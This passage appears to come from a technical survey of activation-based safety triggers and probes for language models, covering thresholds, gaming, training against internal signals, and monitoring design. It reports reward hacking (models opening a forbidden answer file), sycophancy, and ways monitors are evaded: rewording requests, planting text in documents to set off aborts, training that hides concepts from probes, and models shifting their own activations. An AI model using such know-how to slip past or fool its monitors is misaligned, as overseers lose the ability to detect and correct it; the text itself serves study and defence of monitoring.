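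The table assumes that every action works whenever the trigger fires, which makes the logit change look better than it is. If the logit change prevented only half of the harmful answers it was applied to, its lowest total cost would be 5,450, compared with 2,200 for refusals. Any comparison of actions therefore has to include both their cost and their effectiveness. A system can also use more than one threshold, with a mild action at a low score and a drastic one only at a high score.

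Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds in a similar way, by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on legitimate security questions. Because these weights apply to rates, they also reflect how rare attacks are. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weights would treat each miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on ordinary traffic, even though the weight for misses is ten times smaller.

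The low weight on security questions means accepting more false alarms for the people who ask them. The window probe flagged 0.7% of short requests from ordinary traffic but 6.7% of short, legitimate questions about security. If the errors were independent, somebody who asked 20 such questions would have a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. This would barely change the average across all users, because most of them never ask about security.

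## Gaming: when there is an incentive to move the trigger

Gaming occurs when a person benefits from the trigger firing or not firing, or when a training process rewards either outcome. This incentive makes the trigger a less reliable detector of what it was built to detect. A trigger can also misfire without any such incentive, for example on a long document or an unfamiliar subject.

Error rates measured on ordinary test data don't hold when someone has an incentive to move the trigger. If a trigger misses 5% of harmful requests and the misses are independent, someone who tries 20 versions of a request has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it.

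A change in the signal does not prove gaming. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026), models repeated one sentence turn after turn while being shown a safety monitor's score for it. The scores drifted by tens of points on a scale of 0 to 100. They did the same when the displayed numbers were random, so the drift was a misfire rather than a response to the incentive.

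### Users who want silence and users who want an alarm

Some users try to avoid the trigger because they want a harmful answer. Others, such as a novelist writing about a poisoning, have a legitimate request that keeps setting it off, and they also reword the request until something works. Other research has shown that activation detectors can be evaded, so a low miss rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that a detector will catch determined users. Paid attacks, like those on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, are a better test.

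The incentive to set off the trigger gets less attention than the incentive to avoid it. A model's activations depend on everything it reads, including web pages, emails and reviews that other people wrote. If the trigger responds to the text of a document, whoever wrote that text has some influence over the trigger. A company might want assistants to refuse to summarise a critical article about it, or want a rival's agent to stop halfway through a task.

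As with any false alarm, the damage depends mostly on the action. If the trigger aborts the task, an outsider who can set it off can stop the task, which is another reason to reserve aborts for cases that a second check has confirmed. Anthropic paid its testers for getting harmful answers past the system, so their results don't show how easily an outsider could set off the trigger.

### What training does to a trigger

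If training lowers the reward whenever a trigger fires, the model can learn to earn more in two ways. It can stop doing what the trigger detects, or it can carry on while the signal fades. Ignoring false alarms, the firing rate combines the two:

share of responses that fire = share with the behaviour × share of those that the trigger detects

Suppose a model cheats on 40% of its tasks and the trigger detects 90% of the cheating, so it fires on 36% of tasks. After training, it fires on 2%. That rate would result if cheating had fallen to 2.2% of tasks with detection still at 90%, but also if the model still cheated on 40% of tasks and detection had fallen to 5%.

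Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire, derive these two routes from the training objective. In simplified form, let P(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and s(y) the penalty that the trigger gives it. The expected penalty is the sum of P(y) s(y) over all responses, and a small training step changes it by about

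Σ s(y) ΔP(y) + Σ P(y) Δs(y)

The first sum covers changes in what the model writes, and the second covers changes in the score of the same text that occur because training has altered the activations.

Developers can control how much pressure training puts on the second sum. If they let gradients pass through the score, training works on both sums directly. If they treat each score as a fixed number, the direct pressure on the second sum disappears, although the activations still shift as the weights change. If they compute the scores on a frozen copy of the model, Δs is zero, because the copy always gives the same text the same score. Goodfire used a frozen copy in earlier work that rewarded a model for fewer hallucinations. Even with a frozen copy, the model can learn to write bad responses that receive good scores.

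Rewarding a model for activating a feature has the same weakness in reverse. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the probe to the reward, performance collapsed. The probe's reliability on solutions the model was already writing doesn't guarantee reliability on what the model writes when it is rewarded for a high probe score.

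An alternative to penalising flagged responses is to screen them out of training. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, found that penalties worked better than screening. With inaccurate monitors, however, penalties also harmed the model's coding more than screening did. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

### Goodfire's probes as rewards

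Fel and colleagues tested penalties of this kind on Qwen3.5-9B using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. A second file held the exact number, but the model was instructed not to open it. The model could earn full marks without breaking this rule, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

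For each attempt, the program took the highest reading M at any token along a direction for cheating in layer 19. It compared this with the other attempts at the same puzzle, in groups of 32, and subtracted the result from the reward r:

r′ = r − λ (M − group average) / (group standard deviation)

The strength λ was at most 0.4. Suppose two attempts solve the puzzle immediately and each earn a reward of 1. With λ at 0.4, an attempt whose reading is two standard deviations above average ends up with 0.2, while one whose reading is half a standard deviation below average ends up with 1.2.

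Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. A penalty along the real directions nearly eliminated this cheating within about ten updates, and the model eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. Removing the cheating attempts from training worked in only one run out of three.

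The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on and in which another forbidden file held the best move. The original model opened this file in 30% of cases. Models opened it in 99% of cases after ordinary Countdown training and in at most 0.4% after training with the penalty. Honest solutions rose from 26% to between 48% and 71%, and the best result came from using scores computed on a frozen model.

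Fel and colleagues measured cheating by counting file openings, so the evidence that it fell doesn't depend on the probe. To check the probe, they ran the original model's old attempts through the trained model and tested whether the original probe could still separate forbidden file calls from permitted ones. Its balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) began at 98%. It fell to 57% when gradients had passed through the score, and to 87–90% otherwise. A newly fitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every version.

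This check used attempts from the original model, so it shows that the probes can still detect the old way of cheating but can't show whether they would detect a new one that only the trained model would use.

A second experiment, on harmful answers, was a harder test because the whole reward came from the internal score, although a separate term kept the model close to a reference model. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The harm score runs from 0 to 1, and the safe prompts come from XSTest. The last column shows how well the original model's probe still separated harmful answers from safe ones.

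| Training | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | Same, on prompts not used for selection | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Penalty, gradients through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the current model | 0.01 | 80% | 72% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |

Using the score as a reward without passing gradients through it removed more harm and preserved the probe, but also made the model refuse many more safe requests. Longer training made both approaches worse. After 400 updates with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. With the frozen copy, extended training produced long moralising passages and repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. These results come from one run per setting.

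### The case against training on internal signals

Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that some researchers regard this sort of training as taboo. The LessWrong thread *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, which predates the Countdown results, calls it "The Most Forbidden Technique". It argues that penalising a bad thought teaches the model to have the same thought where the detector can't find it. The behaviour then continues unseen, and the developer loses a tool that would have been useful for other purposes.

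Goodfire proposed splitting each training update into meaningful components and choosing which to apply. A commenter in the thread objected that this helps only if developers know and correctly interpret every component, because selection pressure would otherwise shift to the components they don't understand.

The Countdown results don't answer this objection. Fel and colleagues knew which concept to look for and had labelled examples of it, so they could fit a new probe. A developer worried about an unknown form of deception has neither. Fel and colleagues accept that a model could hide a concept in ways they haven't studied, and that nobody knows whether their results hold for the largest models. According to Booth, the models they tested were roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

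*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends research into training on internal signals. It argues that training tends to take the easiest path to a higher reward. If good behaviour is nearly as easy to learn as bad behaviour, a penalty only has to make the bad behaviour slightly less favourable, and doesn't have to block every way of evading it. A commenter on the post adds that all training optimises some imperfect proxy. Developers accept this when they train on behaviour, so it is not obvious why they should rule out training on internal signals.

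Countdown fits this argument because the model could get full reward by permitted means, which makes it a favourable case. When cheating is rewarded and the model can't find an honest solution, the easiest option may be to change the signal.

Internal signals are mainly for monitoring, and a monitor is valuable partly because the model hasn't been trained to look good on it. Using the monitor as a reward removes that advantage. Doing so seems reasonable for a behaviour such as opening a file, which developers can verify in other ways. It is much harder to justify for deception, where the internal signal may be the only evidence they have.

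### Developers and their benchmarks

Developers can game a trigger without meaning to, by trying many features, layers and thresholds and reporting the best. Suppose a developer tests 200 features on 100 examples, and each feature's true accuracy is 80%. The measured accuracies will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 200 will appear to be about 90% accurate. On new examples, its accuracy will fall back to about 80%.

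The choice of steering strengths in *GAPS* carried this risk, and Fel and colleagues guarded against it by holding some prompts out of the selection. For each model, they picked the trained version with the lowest harm score among those that kept 95% of the model's usefulness and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. Both rewarded Mistral models in the table answered 80% of the safe prompts used for selection, but only 72% and 67% of the held-out ones, which is below the requirement. The unmodified model also did 7 points worse on the held-out prompts, so much of the gap comes from harder questions.

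### Whether models can move their own features

A model could also move a trigger during a conversation, without any training, if it had some control over its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for such control by asking models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Other prompts promised a reward or a punishment for thinking about the word. Models could shift their activations towards the word, as measured by cosine similarity with a vector for it.

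In a 2026 study by Kowalski and colleagues, summarised by Baldelli and colleagues, nearly every model tested could make a named concept easier to detect. Asking the models not to think about the concept only returned the signal to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned the concept.

These instructions name the concept, which makes the task easier than moving a signal with only a score as feedback. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations, then asked the models to produce activations that matched a given label. They concluded that models can control some of their internal activity.

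Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, pointed out a simpler explanation. If the sentences labelled 1 are all about kindness, the model can produce matching activations by writing another kind sentence. They therefore made four models repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns, showed them a score after each turn, and asked them to maximise it. The score rewarded one label of a probe in one condition and the opposite label in another.

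In 45 of 120 tests, the two conditions differed significantly in the expected direction. Half of the tests measured the probe's output, and the other half measured how the model itself classified the sentence. For Qwen3-8B, 19 of 30 tests were significant, but for Qwen3-32B only 6 of 30 were.

All the effects were below 0.5 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, or on Cohen's h, a similar measure for percentages. Aoki and colleagues call these effects small, but one near 0.5 could matter to a trigger. If the scores of harmful cases follow a bell curve and a trigger catches 90% of them, it would catch only 78% after every score fell by half a standard deviation.

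Baldelli and colleagues separated the two explanations more fully, using 42 signals. They measured changes on a scale where the middle 98% of reference sentences span 100 points. When models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its signals by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B moved its signals by 11. But each model could move the other models' signals by similar amounts, so they had probably learned which sentences score well and didn't need special access to their own activations.

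The researchers kept the sentence fixed and compared sessions in which ten models tried to raise the score with sessions in which they tried to lower it, after subtracting the effect of random feedback. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. For the other seven models, the gap was at most 0.2 points in either direction.

They then replaced these signals with monitors for deception and five other concepts, and tested eight models on sentences the monitors already flagged. Only Qwen3.5-27B showed an effect, of about one point, and it came from raising the score. On average over the monitors, no model lowered its score when asked to. Letting the models reason first had no lasting effect either. For models of this size (9 to 32 billion parameters), deliberate control is therefore a much smaller problem than the drift of tens of points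 under random feedback. The largest models may differ, but nobody has published the same test on them.

### Design responses

The simplest precaution is a second probe that plays no part in training. In the Mistral and Llama runs that used a difference of means as the reward, the original model's probe served as this separate detector, and its AUROC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84 or 0.85. But a separate probe is not enough when gradients pass through the score. Training against one probe at layer 19 damaged the original probes from about layer 6 onwards, so a spare probe at another layer could fail together with the first. The second probe also becomes part of the training if developers keep adjusting the training until that probe's results look good.

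Regularly refitting the trigger is the countermeasure with the best evidence. New linear probes recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on Countdown. In detecting harmful answers, they still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 after 400 updates, by which point the original probe was worse than guessing. Refitting needs fresh labels from a source other than the trigger, because the trigger's own labels would repeat its misses.

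Refitting the monitor is different from refitting the signal that training uses. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the direction of an unwanted concept and removed it while training continued. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the concept came back in a form that a new linear probe could detect. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe detected almost nothing, but a small neural probe could still detect the concept almost perfectly and the network still used it. This supports the worry in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* about methods that keep retraining their probe. The experiment was a single run on a toy model, so the step counts don't transfer to real models.

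An independent check on the text or the behaviour can distinguish between the two explanations for a falling firing rate. On Countdown, counting file openings fully distinguished between them.

But reading the text isn't always enough. Fel and colleagues also studied a stage of training that made the model OLMo 3 more likely to change its answer when a user objected. A language model judge found signs of sycophancy in under 1% of the training examples. The researchers detected the problem only when they asked the model factual questions, challenged its answers and counted how often it gave way. A check on behaviour therefore has to include situations that would bring it out.

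Logging every firing is the least tested of these measures. Logs can reveal a user who sets off the trigger 19 times and then succeeds, or a document that stops every agent that opens it. They should record the score, threshold, model version and action, so that a developer can tell a change in traffic from a change in the trigger. A comparison group is also necessary. Without the random-feedback sessions, the drift in Baldelli and colleagues' study would have looked like deliberate control.

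A log of firings contains no misses, so developers also need to save and review a random sample of cases where the trigger did not fire. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 300 of them, the miss rate among all cases where it did not fire is probably below 1%. But if a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no examples of it, whether or not the trigger was working.
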